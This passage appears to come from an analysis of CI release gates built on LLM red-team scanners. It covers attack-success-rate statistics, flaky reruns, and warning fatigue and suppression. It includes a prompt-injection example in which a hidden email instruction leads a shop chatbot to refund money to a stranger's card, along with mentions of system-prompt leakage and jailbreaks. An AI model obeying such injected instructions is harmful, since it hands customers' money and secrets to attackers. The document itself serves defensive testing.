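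*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a related problem in research on attacks. If researchers count a prompt as successful when any of several tries works, they can raise the attack success rate (ASR) of any jailbreak by trying more often, and the ASR no longer measures the same thing. Similarly, if a gate accepts a build that passes any one of several runs, the team can improve its chance of passing by running the scan more often.

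The table assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Results vary less when a scan replays a fixed list of prompts. If prompt $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the variance of the number of successes is $\sum p_i(1-p_i)$, which for a given average is largest when all the $p_i$ are equal. In the extreme case, eight prompts out of 100 always work and the rest never do, so the ASR is 8% and the gate fails on every run. The 45% is therefore close to a worst case for a fixed list, and how close depends on how many of the prompts are borderline.

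### Where the variation comes from

Two scans of the same build can give different results because the model may generate different words, the provider's servers may process the request differently, or the scanner may generate different attacks. The provider may also have changed the model between scans, or the team may have upgraded the scanner.

By design, a language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, weighted by probability, and at a higher temperature it picks unlikely tokens more often. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. At a temperature of 1.0, changing only the seed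 changed the label on 13% to 24% of them.

These changes are on single prompts and partly cancel out in the total, so they don't mean that the ASR moves by 20 points. The prompts were also plain requests without jailbreaks. But the changes suggest that a fixed list contains both stable and borderline prompts, and that some subjects have far more borderline ones. Larsen counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. By that measure, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A gate on copyright would probably be much more erratic than one on self-harm, even with the same number of prompts.

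Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always take the most probable token, but results can still vary between runs. At this setting, 5% to 12% of Larsen's requests changed label between seeds, though the judge caused some of those changes. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why model services still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order is affected by how many requests the server processes in a batch, which depends on how many other customers are using the service. A tiny difference in the total can change which token the model picks, and this changes the rest of the reply. Erez and colleagues ran their scans of garak at temperature zero and expected most of the remaining variation between runs to come from the model services.

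Attacks that a model generates anew for each run add more variation. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, repeated four kinds of automated jailbreak with five seeds each. For most combinations of attack, target and judge, the highest and lowest ASR were up to 20 points apart, and the largest gap was 50 points. They used only ten prompts, so one changed outcome moved the ASR by 10 points. The judge can also add noise. With the Crescendo attack, the share of prompts that the judge classified as harmful ten times in a row fell from 86% to 32% when the researchers raised the judge's temperature from 0 to 1.

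Other measurements from 2026 give a wide range:

| Source | What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the ASR |
|---|---|---|
| *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) | An attacker model's side of a conversation, over three identical runs | 0 to 11.5 points, average 7.1 |
| *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026), three attack methods | Planted documents, written again by a language model | Averages of 2.1 to 2.4 points |
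| *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, a fourth method | A planted text, improved by random word changes | Average of 4.2 points |

The first row looks alarming mainly because the tests were small. The reported averages and deviations are consistent with ten tasks in one setting and six in the other, so one extra success would add 10 points in the first and about 17 in the second. By comparison, chance alone gives the 100-attempt gate a standard deviation of about 2 points at a true ASR of 4% and 2.7 points at 8%. None of these experiments repeated a release scan on an unchanged product, which would be the most useful measurement and an easy one to make.

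Changes to the model are harder to spot. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that providers may modify a model for safety, cost or infrastructure reasons, often without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities that each model gave to its first token. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the services. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details when asked, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. The method can't tell whether a change made a model easier to attack, but it shows that the same build may be using a different model even a few weeks later.

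A new scanner version has a similar effect, since garak's developers expect scores to fall as they add and improve probes. Rerunning the scan can't average out either kind of change. If the provider weakened the model's refusals on Tuesday, every scan on Wednesday will include the effect, and the developer whose change happens to be in the pipeline will get the blame.

### Twenty-five categories

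When one category over its limit is enough to fail the gate, every extra category adds a chance of a false failure. Suppose the team has tuned each category so that a sound build fails it only 5% of the time. With 25 independent categories, the chance of at least one false failure is

$$1 - 0.95^{25} \approx 0.72$$

The gate therefore blocks a sound build about 72% of the time. In the 100-attempt example, a build at 4% fails 21% of the time. If every category used that gate, a build at 4% in all of them would fail more than 99% of the time.

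Twenty-five is a realistic number of categories because Erez and colleagues tested that many in garak. To keep the overall false-failure rate at 5%, each category could have a rate of only about 0.2%. The team can reach that rate by raising the thresholds, which lets more bad builds through, or by making more attempts.

### How many attempts are enough

Take one category, and suppose the team wants to block a 4% product no more than 5% of the time (5% one-sided error) and to catch an 8% product at least 80% of the time (80% power). The observed ASR is roughly normally distributed around the true one, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The threshold must sit 1.645 standard errors above 4% and 0.842 standard errors below 8%:

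$$0.04 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{n}} = 0.08 - 0.842\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.0384} + 0.842\sqrt{0.0736}}{0.04}\right)^2 \approx 190$$

This estimate is slightly optimistic because successes come in whole numbers. With 190 attempts and a gate that fails the build at 13 or more successes, the exact binomial false-failure rate is 4.3% and the power is 76%. Meeting both targets takes about 210 attempts.

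If the team also wants the 25-category gate to have an overall false-failure rate of 5%, the same formula gives about 390 attempts per category, or nearly 10,000 in total. These figures are for distinguishing a 4% success rate from an 8% one. Halving that gap would take roughly four times as many attempts, or a little less.

### What a larger scan costs

Erez and colleagues give one of the few published prices for a scan. Generating the target's replies with garak's default evaluators costs $14.86, according to the text of their appendix. The base cost is $14.38 in a chart caption, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The appendix figure is the better one to use because the text defines what it covers. Having Grok-4.1 judge the replies adds $5.25, for a total of about $20. That pays for up to 100 prompts in each of 25 categories.

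If the cost rises in proportion to the number of attempts, 190 attempts per category would cost about $38 and 390 would cost nearly $80. This is little money for a quarterly release. But for a team that scans 20 proposed changes every working day, the $20 scan costs about $100,000 a year and the $38 scan about $190,000, excluding reruns. Scanning an application that sends the model long instructions or calls several tools for each reply will cost more.

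Waiting time may matter more than money. If one attempt takes five seconds and the scanner runs ten at once, 2,500 attempts take about 21 minutes and 4,750 take about 40. Attacks that span several messages take longer, and the provider may limit how many calls the scanner makes at once. By comparison, the median build in a recent study of Java projects on GitHub took about two minutes.

Both pressures push a team toward a smaller scan. Suppose it cuts the example gate to 50 attempts and fails at three successes, which keeps the limit at 6%. The 4% product now fails 32% of the time instead of 21%, and the 8% product passes 23% of the time instead of 18%. If developers can run the scan up to three times to get a pass, the 8% product passes 54% of the time. The additional false failures also give developers more reason to rerun the scan, and the reruns use up some of the savings.

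Some categories are also much more tempting to cut than others. Latent Injection, which hides instructions inside longer texts, accounted for about 47% of the input tokens in the judging costs that Erez and colleagues report, so dropping it would save the most. But it may also be the most important category for a chatbot that reads customers' documents.

### What developers do about intermittent failures

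Static analysis is a poor guide to why a build's result changes between runs, because the same code and settings normally produce the same warnings. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, found that static analysis jobs made up only 0.66% of intermittent failures. In the 20 cases they examined, the failures came from problems such as network errors and changes in outside repositories, not from the analysis itself. Ordinary software tests are a better guide. Developers call a test or build "flaky" if it can both pass and fail on the same code, and researchers have studied how developers deal with flakiness on several large platforms.

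For *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI*, Durieux, Le Goues and colleagues (2020) recorded 3.3 million builds in late 2019 and checked back to see which had new start times. They had to collect the data live because Travis CI erased a build's original result when somebody restarted it. Developers had restarted at least 1.7% of the builds, and 47% of the restarted builds went from failing to passing. Developers made 42% of the restarts within half an hour of the start of the first run. In projects that used restarts, the median pull request took 48 hours to merge if it included a restarted build and 16 hours if it didn't. Some of that gap may exist because harder changes break more builds and take longer to review.

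The newer study by Ge and Zhang covers 4.9 million builds from 1,960 Java projects in 2023 and 2024. Of these builds, 3.2% ran more than once, but about two-thirds of those had only been waiting for a maintainer's approval. Of the remaining 52,610 builds (about 1.1% of the total), 68% contained a job that both passed and failed. More than 10,000 needed at least two reruns before the result changed, and some needed 20.

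Rates measured across all builds look low because most builds pass and nobody has a reason to rerun them. The rate after a failure is more relevant to a gate. In *Repeated Builds During Code Review*, Maipradit, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied ten years of code reviews at OpenStack, an open-source cloud computing project where developers can repeat a build by typing "recheck" in a comment. Among reviews with a failed build, 55% included at least one recheck. Developers rechecked 26% of the individual versions of a change that failed, and 42% of the rechecked versions eventually passed.

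OpenStack's guidelines tell developers not to recheck a failure just to see whether it happens again, because computing time is scarce. Maipradit and colleagues estimate that rechecks still used 187 years of computing time. In their survey, 17 of 24 developers said they knew how much computing time rechecks take, but only six said that anyone monitored their use. The survey is small, but developers' behaviour over ten years also supports the conclusion that heavy use of computing time does little to discourage reruns when someone else pays for it.

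Developers at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, also usually rerun a job when they are unsure about its result, often several times. *On the Diagnosis of Flaky Job Failures* (Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam, 2025) examined 80 projects there over six and a half years. It classed 18% of completed pipeline jobs as rerun jobs and found that a quarter of all failed jobs were flaky.

### What reruns do to trust

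In *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019), 73% of the developers surveyed said that a flaky test is no longer fully reliable, so developers may start to disregard it and miss a real failure. They seem to lose trust in failures more than in passes. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (Gruber and Fraser, 2022) asked 335 developers how often they or their colleagues reran failing tests without analysing them, and how often they reran passing tests in case of hidden bugs. On a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always), the 102 respondents at BMW averaged 2.5 for failures and 1.5 for passes. The 233 developers recruited worldwide showed no significant difference.

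The BMW result probably applies better to a release gate, because nearly all of the BMW group used continuous integration, compared with a third of the worldwide group. Of the BMW group, 76% said flaky tests very often or always got in the way of merging. Developers who need a pass to continue have a reason to doubt failures more than passes.

For ordinary tests, this bias is often harmless. Gruber and Fraser cite an estimate that about 90% of flakiness comes from the test code rather than the product, so a pass on the second try is usually correct. But in *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021), one practitioner described intermittent failures that people had dismissed as flakes until the memory fault behind them, which was in the product, showed up again at customers' sites.

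If an attack works in one run and fails in the next, the model did give a harmful reply in the first run, provided the evaluator was right. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that one refusal doesn't rule out a harmful answer when someone sends the identical request again. A rerun that passes is evidence that the attack success rate is near the threshold, but it doesn't show that the earlier successful attacks were false alarms.

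### How teams will probably use reruns

Teams with scanner gates will probably rerun failed scans more often than other failed builds, and rarely rerun passes. Several conditions that encourage reruns in ordinary pipelines are stronger here. Developers have good reason to doubt a failure, because many failures are due to chance. A finding usually doesn't point to a line of code, so investigating it takes longer than rerunning the scan. Reruns will also often pass. Suppose four out of five builds have a true ASR of 4% and the fifth has 8%. With the 100-attempt gate, about half of the failed scans come from each kind of build, and 49% of failed scans pass on the first rerun, about as often as restarts succeeded on Travis CI. Roughly one in five of these passing reruns belongs to an 8% build.

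The main reason to doubt that developers will keep rerunning failed scans is that some scans give stable results. If a team replays fixed attacks at temperature zero and most of its failures come from prompts that succeed every time, developers will learn that reruns are useless and may stop. A slow scan could also discourage reruns, although the OpenStack developers kept rechecking when a recheck typically took more than an hour and a half. The prediction is strongest for scans that use fresh attacks, make few attempts per category and score near the threshold.

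Many pipelines already keep some of the records a team would need to test this. GitHub numbers each attempt at a build in the `run_attempt` field, which is how Ge and Zhang found their reruns, but it keeps the build history for only three months by default. For a scanner, the team would also need to record the number of attempts and successes in each category, the threshold, and the versions of the product, model, attacks, evaluator and scanner. It should keep every run, including those replaced by a later pass, and link scans of identical code, because a developer can also trigger a new scan by submitting a trivial change. Recording who requested each rerun, and whether they had opened the log first, would distinguish reruns requested after some thought from those requested just in the hope of a pass.

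If the prediction is right, reruns should be much more common after failures than after passes, and most common when a category has only just exceeded its limit. Reruns should also be more common after failed scans than after failed compilation or static analysis jobs in the same pipeline. The prediction is wrong if developers rerun passes near the limit about as often as failures, or if they usually read the successful attacks before trying again.

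## How developers respond to warnings in a build pipeline

When a rerun doesn't clear a failed scan, someone has to decide what to do about the findings. Research on static analysis shows fairly clearly that developers leave most warnings unfixed when nothing depends on fixing them, but usually fix the ones that break a build. However, the warnings that teams allow to break builds are mostly about code style, so developers may not respond the same way to a successful jailbreak.

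### What developers say

In *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Sixteen worked at a large company and four were graduate students with industry experience. Most also worked through a tool's warnings aloud while the researchers watched.

All 20 developers thought the tools were worth using, but 19 struggled to understand the results, 17 complained about customising the tool and 15 about how it fitted into their work. Fourteen complained about false positives and long lists of warnings, the usual explanation for why developers ignore these tools. Nine mentioned poor support for teams. The counts don't measure how much each problem mattered to the developers, all of whom had at least tried a tool. Still, a tool with no false positives would have left most of the complaints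 unresolved. The most common difficulty was that the tool offered no fix, or a bad one.

Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues (2020) surveyed 56 developers and interviewed 11 more for *How Developers Engage with Static Analysis Tools in Different Contexts*. About 71% of those surveyed said they pay attention to different warnings depending on whether they are writing code, reviewing a colleague's or dealing with the pipeline. For example, they put error handling first in the pipeline and style first in review. Yet 78% used the same tool settings everywhere, so they were filtering the warnings themselves. A low fix rate in one context is therefore weak evidence of how developers would treat the same warning in another.

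Developers in the survey also reported how they choose which warnings to look at. Severity was the most common answer in all three settings, at 35% to 49%, and team policy came second. These answers don't closely match what developers do with real warnings.

### Warnings that block nothing

In *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?*, Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams (2019) studied five large open-source projects that had used Coverity, a commercial static analysis tool, for at least five years. Developers from all five confirmed that they monitor its reports. After cleaning the data, the researchers followed 39,495 alerts.

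They counted an alert as fixed only if somebody had changed the affected file between Coverity's last report of the alert and its disappearance. The change also had to leave the file in place and add no instruction to suppress the alert. This is stricter than counting every vanished warning as a fix, which Kang and colleagues found unreliable, but an unrelated edit to the same file could still count.

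| Project | Alerts fixed | Alerts marked as false positives | Alerts fixed, leaving out those marked false or intentional | Median days to fix | Median lines changed in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 37% | 4% | 40% | 245 | 3 |
| Firefox | 48% | 7% | 57% | 124 | 5 |
| Samba | 27% | 3% | 29% | 40 | 2 |
| Kodi | 50% | 4% | 60% | 36 | 4 |
| Ovirt-engine | 31% | 44% | 64% | 96 | 7 |

The fourth column is calculated from the paper's counts, and the others come from Imtiaz and colleagues. "Intentional" is Coverity's label for an alert that is correct about code the developer wrote that way on purpose. The median project fixed 36.7% of its alerts, compared with 13% in an earlier study of projects using SonarQube, a rival tool. The rate is probably higher in part because Coverity covers only security and reliability and doesn't report minor style issues.

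Even small fixes took a long time. The median Linux fix changed three lines and came 245 days after Coverity first reported the problem. The delay might come from the work of understanding the alert, since typing three lines takes little time and a count of changed lines doesn't include the time spent working out which ones to change. The sample also contains only alerts that developers fixed, so the hard ones may still be unfixed.

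Coverity's severity ratings had no significant relation to the time to fix in four of the five projects. In Linux, the median was 217 days for high-severity alerts and 206 for low. Only Kodi fit developers' claim that they fix severe alerts first, with 2 days for high severity and 416 for low. Developers' own labels predicted fix time better. Alerts that somebody had marked as a bug got significantly faster fixes in Linux, Firefox and Kodi, although they took longer in Samba. Developers may well prioritize alerts by their own estimate of severity rather than the tool's.

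### Warnings that break the build

Zampetti, Scalabrino and colleagues (2017), in *How Open Source Projects use Static Code Analysis Tools*, studied 20 popular Java projects that ran static analysis in their pipelines. Most of the builds that these tools broke had violated coding standards, and a few lacked licence notices. Tools that look for bugs or vulnerabilities broke builds less often, and some projects set them to report problems without failing the build. *Styler* (2019), a paper on repairing formatting errors automatically, reports that these projects used seven tools, most commonly Checkstyle, which checks coding conventions.

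Zampetti and colleagues found that when a warning blocked a build, developers resolved the failure quickly by fixing the problem rather than disabling the warning.

Strict style rules and optional bug checks also appear in a larger sample. Vassallo and colleagues read the contribution guidelines and settings files of 176 popular projects on GitHub. Of these, 66% defined how to use a static analysis tool, but only 37% required contributors to use one. These are written requirements, which are weaker than a pipeline step that blocks the merge, so the share with a real gate could be lower. A tool was required by 66% of the 44 most popular projects and 18% of the 44 least popular. Of the 58 projects that specified which checks they wanted, 88% required the tool only for style, and just one asked contributors to check for bugs and vulnerabilities.

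*Beyond the YAML File* (Khatami, Brandt and Zaidman, 2026) provides the most recent evidence, which covers failures of every kind. The study collected 258,300 run records from GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service. These came from 765 of the 952 repositories on its initial list; the rest had no runs to collect. The findings on how people respond to failures come from only 21 repositories, four of which had no failures, because the commits and discussions had to be read by hand.

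In 13 of the remaining 17 repositories, developers fixed failures within a day. In six they left failures on the main branch for longer, sometimes for months, and in four they ignored failures or abandoned the failing check. A repository could show more than one of these patterns, and the researchers counted a pattern even if they saw it only once, so we can't tell from these counts what share of failures developers fix promptly.

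The individual cases are more informative than the counts. A reviewer at one project merged a change with the comment "LGTM [looks good to me], fedora failure is unrelated". The same reviewer offered to remove the test coverage check, writing "I have not looked at the results in years". Another project disabled two workflows that kept failing. A third had switched off its scans with CodeQL, a security analysis tool, and hadn't run them for years, but its settings file was still there, so anyone counting settings files would have recorded the project as scanning its code for vulnerabilities.

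*Continuous Integration Theater* (2019) reports that 1,072 of 1,270 projects had left at least one build broken for more than four days. But the researchers chose four days because it was the third quartile of all the durations, so about three-quarters of the breaks ended sooner. A project also needed only one long break to be counted.

### How much of this is alert fatigue?

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to findings when many of them prove useless. In its simple form, the theory predicts that a developer who meets enough false alarms will stop looking at all of the tool's output, including the accurate findings. Some of the comments developers made to Johnson and colleagues fit this prediction. One recalled a long list from FindBugs, a free tool for Java, as "a bunch of junk to sift through" and didn't want to bother with it. However, none of these studies measured fatigue directly,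 because none followed the same people through a run of false alarms.

The Coverity data don't fit well with the simple theory that false alarms make developers give up on warnings in general. Ovirt-engine had by far the noisiest results, and its developers marked 44% of all alerts, more than a thousand, as false positives. Yet they fixed about 64% of the alerts they hadn't marked as false or intentional, the highest share of the five projects. The ranking itself isn't reliable, because a project that sorts its alerts less carefully leaves more false alarms among the rest. This may fully explain Samba's low share of 29%, but it doesn't undermine Ovirt-engine's own figure.

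They were also selective, fixing 91% of the alerts about bad casts (code that treats an object as the wrong type) but under 2% of those about useless calls. The tool, the project and the developers were the same in both cases, and the fixes to bad casts show that the developers were still reading Coverity's reports.

A weaker version of the theory is still plausible. Developers may learn which rules waste their time and skip those warnings, while still reading the others. This version is worth applying to red-team scanners because Erez and colleagues found evaluators that were nearly always right in one attack category and nearly always wrong in another.

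There is some evidence that warnings also go unfixed for several other reasons. The best documented is unclear messages, which 19 of Johnson's 20 developers cited. Another is the lack of an owner. In online discussions run by Vassallo and colleagues, developers wanted to hear about their own mistakes but disabled warnings about code they had inherited. Two of their interviewees also said that stakeholders outside the team sometimes make poor choices about which warnings to monitor.

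The most telling evidence that effort deters developers from fixing warnings comes from a study in which someone else did the work. Marcilio (2019) wrote a program that repairs violations of 11 SonarQube rules and sent 920 of its fixes to open-source Java projects. The maintainers accepted 84% of them, nearly all without changes, so they evidently didn't mind having the violations fixed, even though they had left them in the code. However, developers already fix violations of these 11 rules often, and maintainers might have accepted fewer fixes for less popular rules.

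Low perceived risk is harder to isolate. Developers marked from 2% of alerts in Samba to 14% in Kodi as intentional, which gives a rough idea of how often they accepted an alert as correct but left the code unchanged.

The distinction matters because each cause calls for a different remedy, and a team that blames fatigue for everything will spend its effort on false positives. The causes should leave different traces in a team's records:

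| Cause | What the records would show | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | People open fewer findings after a run of false ones, even in cases where the finding is accurate | A more accurate evaluator |
| Unclear finding | People open the finding, ask questions and then do nothing | A better explanation and a suggested fix |
| No owner | Findings stay unassigned, and assigned ones do better | A named person for each kind of finding |
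| Costly fix | People agree that the problem is real and postpone it | A ready-made fix, or time set aside |
| Low perceived risk | People agree that the finding is accurate and close it | Evidence of real harm, or dropping the check |

### Why style rules block and security checks only warn

Zampetti's result may show that blocking makes developers fix problems, but the causation also runs the other way. Teams decide which rules can break a build, and a sensible team picks rules that people can follow easily. Formatting rules are among the easiest because they are almost never wrong, the message shows the line, and whoever made the change can fix it in a minute.

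Noise makes a security check far more expensive to obey. Let $a$ be the time it takes to read a finding and decide whether it is real, $b$ the time to fix a real one, and $p$ the share of findings that are real. The time spent for each real problem fixed is

$$T = \frac{a}{p} + b$$

For a formatting rule, $p$ is close to 1 and both times are tiny. Suppose that reading a scanner transcript takes ten minutes. If 31% of findings are real, as in the earlier example with PyRIT's goal check, a developer would read for about 32 minutes per real problem before starting to fix it. At 14%, the rate for the illustrative text-matching evaluator, the reading would take about 71 minutes.

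Blocked builds also take up work time. *Why do Automated Builds Break?* examined 3,214 builds at a large software company over six months. Nearly 18% of them broke, taking up an estimated 905 to 2,035 hours of work, or about 1.6 to 3.5 hours per broken build. The 100-attempt gate from the last section wrongly blocks 21% of acceptable builds. A team that scans 20 acceptable changes a day would have about four false failures, which would take up 7 to 15 hours of work at the same rate. This estimate is probably too high for a scanner that runs on separate pull requests, since the company's figure includes breakages that held up other people. Even a quarter of that time would lead to an argument about whether the gate should block anything.

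Some teams tolerate many build failures caused by analysis tools. *A Tale of CI Build Failures* (Vassallo, Schermann and colleagues, 2017) cites a Microsoft project in which such tools caused about 40% of 69 failed builds. Teams can evidently keep a blocking check that fails often if each failure is easy to fix.

### What a team can do about a scanner finding

A scanner finding includes a transcript but doesn't identify a line of code to fix. A team that uses another company's model usually can't retrain it either, so the team has to change something around the model.

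A shop might have a support chatbot that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. The scanner emails the chatbot a hidden instruction to refund an order to a stranger's card, and the chatbot follows it in 12 of 100 attempts.

The quickest response is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the application sends to the model before the user's message. In five minutes, a developer can add a sentence telling the model to treat emails as information and never as orders. But the prompt also applies to every other conversation, so the edit could make the chatbot refuse honest requests or do worse in another attack category. After fixing a static-analysis warning, a developer can rerun the tool and see that the warning has gone, but it is hard to tell whether a prompt edit worked. If the next scan records 8 successful attacks instead of 12, the drop of 4 points is about the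 size of the standard error of the difference (4.2 points), so chance could easily explain it.

Another option is a guardrail that screens each email before the model reads it. This adds delay and cost to every message, and the guardrail also makes mistakes. At a shop that gets 10,000 customer emails a day, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of them would block 100. Someone also has to run the filter and answer complaints.

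The team can also restrict the chatbot's tools. If ordinary code allows refunds only to the card that paid for the order, the attack can't take any money, whatever the model outputs. This is clearly the best remedy for this finding, but it may require a product manager's agreement and might not clear the release gate. An evaluator that checks only the chatbot's reply will still record a successful attack if the chatbot agrees to the refund, even though the code blocks it.

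The team can also switch to another model, which means retesting the whole product and perhaps signing a new contract. The new model may resist this attack but be vulnerable to others. Finally, the team can report the problem to the model's provider and wait for a fix.

Choosing among these remedies is hard, and developers have had similar trouble with security tools. Dark Reading's *What Drives A Developer To Use Security Tools* describes a study in which ten developers used Find Security Bugs, a static analysis tool, on a program with many vulnerabilities. The tool suggested several possible fixes but gave too little information about the advantages and drawbacks of each, and the developers had trouble picking one. It also failed to connect warnings that came from the same underlying problem. Most of those fixes were presumably changes to code that the developers could edit. The remedies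 for a scanner finding are controlled by different people, and a developer whose change is blocked can often use only the first remedy without asking anybody.

That developer may not have caused the problem, either. Khatami and colleagues point out that contributors who encounter a build that was already failing may assume their own change broke it and waste time looking for the mistake. This is even more likely with a scanner, because its results can change when the code hasn't.

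### Which findings will teams fix?

Teams will probably fix findings that a prompt edit can clear, and do so quickly when the harm is obvious from the transcript and someone has just changed the prompt or the tools. Suppose a developer puts a staff discount code into the system prompt, and the next scan gets the chatbot to reveal it. The finding has a clear cause and an obvious owner, and removing the code is easy, so it resembles a formatting error more than most scanner findings do.

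Teams are least likely to fix findings about the model's general behaviour. If an attack gets the shop's chatbot to write malware, the team is likely to answer that a criminal could get malware elsewhere and that the provider should fix the problem. Both points are reasonable, and the finding will stay open. Teams will also leave findings open in categories where nobody agrees on what counts as a successful attack, such as garak's test of controversial topics.

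The worrying findings are the serious ones in between, whose proper remedy is to restrict a tool or redesign a feature. Those changes need agreement from people who never see the pipeline, and a prompt edit that brings the score just under the threshold will look like a solution. Severity labels won't help much, given how little Coverity's mattered. Some also carry almost no information, since DefectDojo files every successful PyRIT attack as high severity.

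In a sample of real scanner findings, prompt edits should be the most common response by a wide margin, and who can make the fix should be a better predictor of whether it gets made than the scanner's severity label. If teams restrict tools or change models as readily as they edit prompts, or if they fix high-severity findings first regardless of who has to do the work, then effort and ownership matter much less here than they seem to in static analysis.

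Fatigue needs a separate test. At intervals, a team could add a few findings it has already confirmed to the scanner's reports and record how many of them people open. If that number falls after a run of false findings in the same category, the weak version of the theory is right. If it falls in every category, the strong version is right too, regardless of what happened at Ovirt-engine. If people open the planted findings as often as before but still don't fix them, a better evaluator won't solve the team's problem.

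### When the gate becomes a warning

A team will probably downgrade a blocking scanner gate to a warning once it has stopped several releases where the team found no real attack or found one it couldn't fix. At four false failures a day, a team would reach ten in three days, so a gate on every change may last weeks rather than years. A gate that runs only before quarterly releases could last much longer because it annoys people less often. A gate required by a customer's contract or a regulator could also last longer, although the team would then be likely to push for a looser threshold.

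Teams that can set the gate separately for each category will probably loosen it first for categories with many false positives and keep blocking on those with few. A test that plants a fake password in the system prompt and searches the replies for it has almost no false positives, and it should remain a blocking check for the same reasons Checkstyle does.

Frequent changes to a gate may be an early sign that developers will ignore its failures. Of the 21 repositories that Khatami and colleagues read closely, five changed their workflow files especially often, and four of those five ignored some failures. None of the other 16 ignored any. The sample is small, and the changes may be a result of the failures as much as a cause. But scanner gates need frequent changes just to keep their thresholds meaningful.

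The switch is easy to date when it is made in the pipeline's settings, because version control keeps the old ones. It is harder to see when people merge despite a failing gate, or when somebody disables the workflow but leaves the file in place, so a study would also need the run records. If those records showed noisy categories still blocking after a year, with thresholds unchanged and teams steadily fixing what the scanner found, that would be strong evidence that developers take jailbreaks more seriously than ordinary security warnings.

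## How warnings get suppressed, and what suppressions hide

A team with a noisy gate can suppress the findings it considers useless, so that the tool stops reporting them, and keep blocking on the rest instead of turning the whole gate into a warning. Static analysis tools have long allowed this. Studies of suppressions have found that many end up suppressing nothing, while a few hide new problems that nobody has looked at.

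### Forms of suppression

The narrowest way to suppress a warning is with a comment in the code. In Pylint, an analysis tool for Python, ending a line with `# pylint: disable=invalid-name` turns off warnings about the name on that line. The same comment at the top of a file turns off the rule for the whole file. A configuration file, kept outside the code, can turn off a rule or a group of rules for the entire project. A baseline is a stored list of the findings that existed on a certain day. The gate fails only on new findings, so a team can add a tool to an old project without first fixing thousands of warnings.

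A suppression can cover few lines but many rules, or one rule across many lines. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes the two options that SonarQube gives Java developers. The comment `//NOSONAR` covers one line but silences every kind of warning there. An annotation can name a single rule, but it covers a whole method or class, including code added later.

Of the ways to suppress warnings, configuration files can affect the most code, and teams rarely change them. Beller, Bholanath and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing the State of Static Analysis*, collected 168,214 configuration files for nine tools and found that over 80% had never changed after their creation. About a third of the changes came in the first week. These files hold all of a tool's settings, not just exclusions, and some of the projects may have been abandoned, but any exclusions in an unchanged file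 are still there.

The argument for suppressing warnings is that developers can then read the rest. Suppose 3 of a scanner's 25 categories have bad evaluators and produce 90 false findings between them, while the other 22 produce 20 findings, 15 of them real. At ten minutes per transcript, a developer needs about 18 hours to read all the findings, and only 14% are real. If the team suppresses the three noisy categories, the developer needs a little over three hours, and 75% of the findings are real. Ovirt-engine's developers may have benefited similarly, since they dismissed many Coverity alerts as false positives and fixed most of the rest.

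*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of language models that sort static analysis warnings, recommends that toolmakers publish a false-positive rate for each rule so that users can switch off noisy rules whose warnings aren't critical to their project. Abramov, a software developer, defends letting people suppress warnings for false positives and special cases. He also describes a useful rule at Facebook that flagged attempts to suppress certain other rules.

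### What became of suppressions in Python projects

The most detailed evidence comes from Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*. They found 7,357 suppression comments in 46 popular Python projects that use Pylint, or 1.1 per 1,000 lines of code. One project, salt, had 3,200 of them, and 14 projects had none.

The researchers tracked suppressions over time in ten of the projects, examining up to 1,000 consecutive commits from each. They compared each commit with the one before it to find deleted suppressions, and listed those still present at the end. For each suppression, they used the line's version control history to find the commit that added it. They checked 20 random histories and found no mistakes.

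The number of suppressions generally grew as the projects did. Buildbot went from none to 157. Large drops often had little to do with anyone reviewing suppressions. When dgl's developers deleted 199 files, the project's count fell from 530 to 230 because the suppression comments were deleted with the code. Developers who removed a suppression usually did so within months, but some suppressions in yapf had lasted more than eight years.

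In the newest versions of the ten projects, 952 of 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) no longer suppressed anything. This can happen when a developer adds a comment to silence a warning about a badly named class, and somebody later renames the class but leaves the comment. In 99 cases, the comment used a rule name that Pylint's developers had since changed. The share varied from 3 of 104 in kedro to 136 of 138 in yapf, but the overall share is still 47% without yapf.

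A useless suppression is mostly clutter until a new warning appears in its range and gets hidden. Pylint can list each hidden warning and the comment that suppresses it, and Hu and colleagues used this list to count what each suppression hid before and after every change to its file. In 59 of 1,537 suppression histories, the count rose although nobody had edited the suppression. Those 59 suppressions came to hide at least 184 additional warnings. The method undercounts because the total stays the same when a single change removes one warning and adds another.

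File-wide comments made up about 6% of suppressions in the newest versions, but they accounted for 34 of the 59 cases in which a later change added warnings that an existing suppression hid. Comments on a single line accounted for only four. On average, the later change came 231 days after the suppression, and in 36 cases a different person made it.

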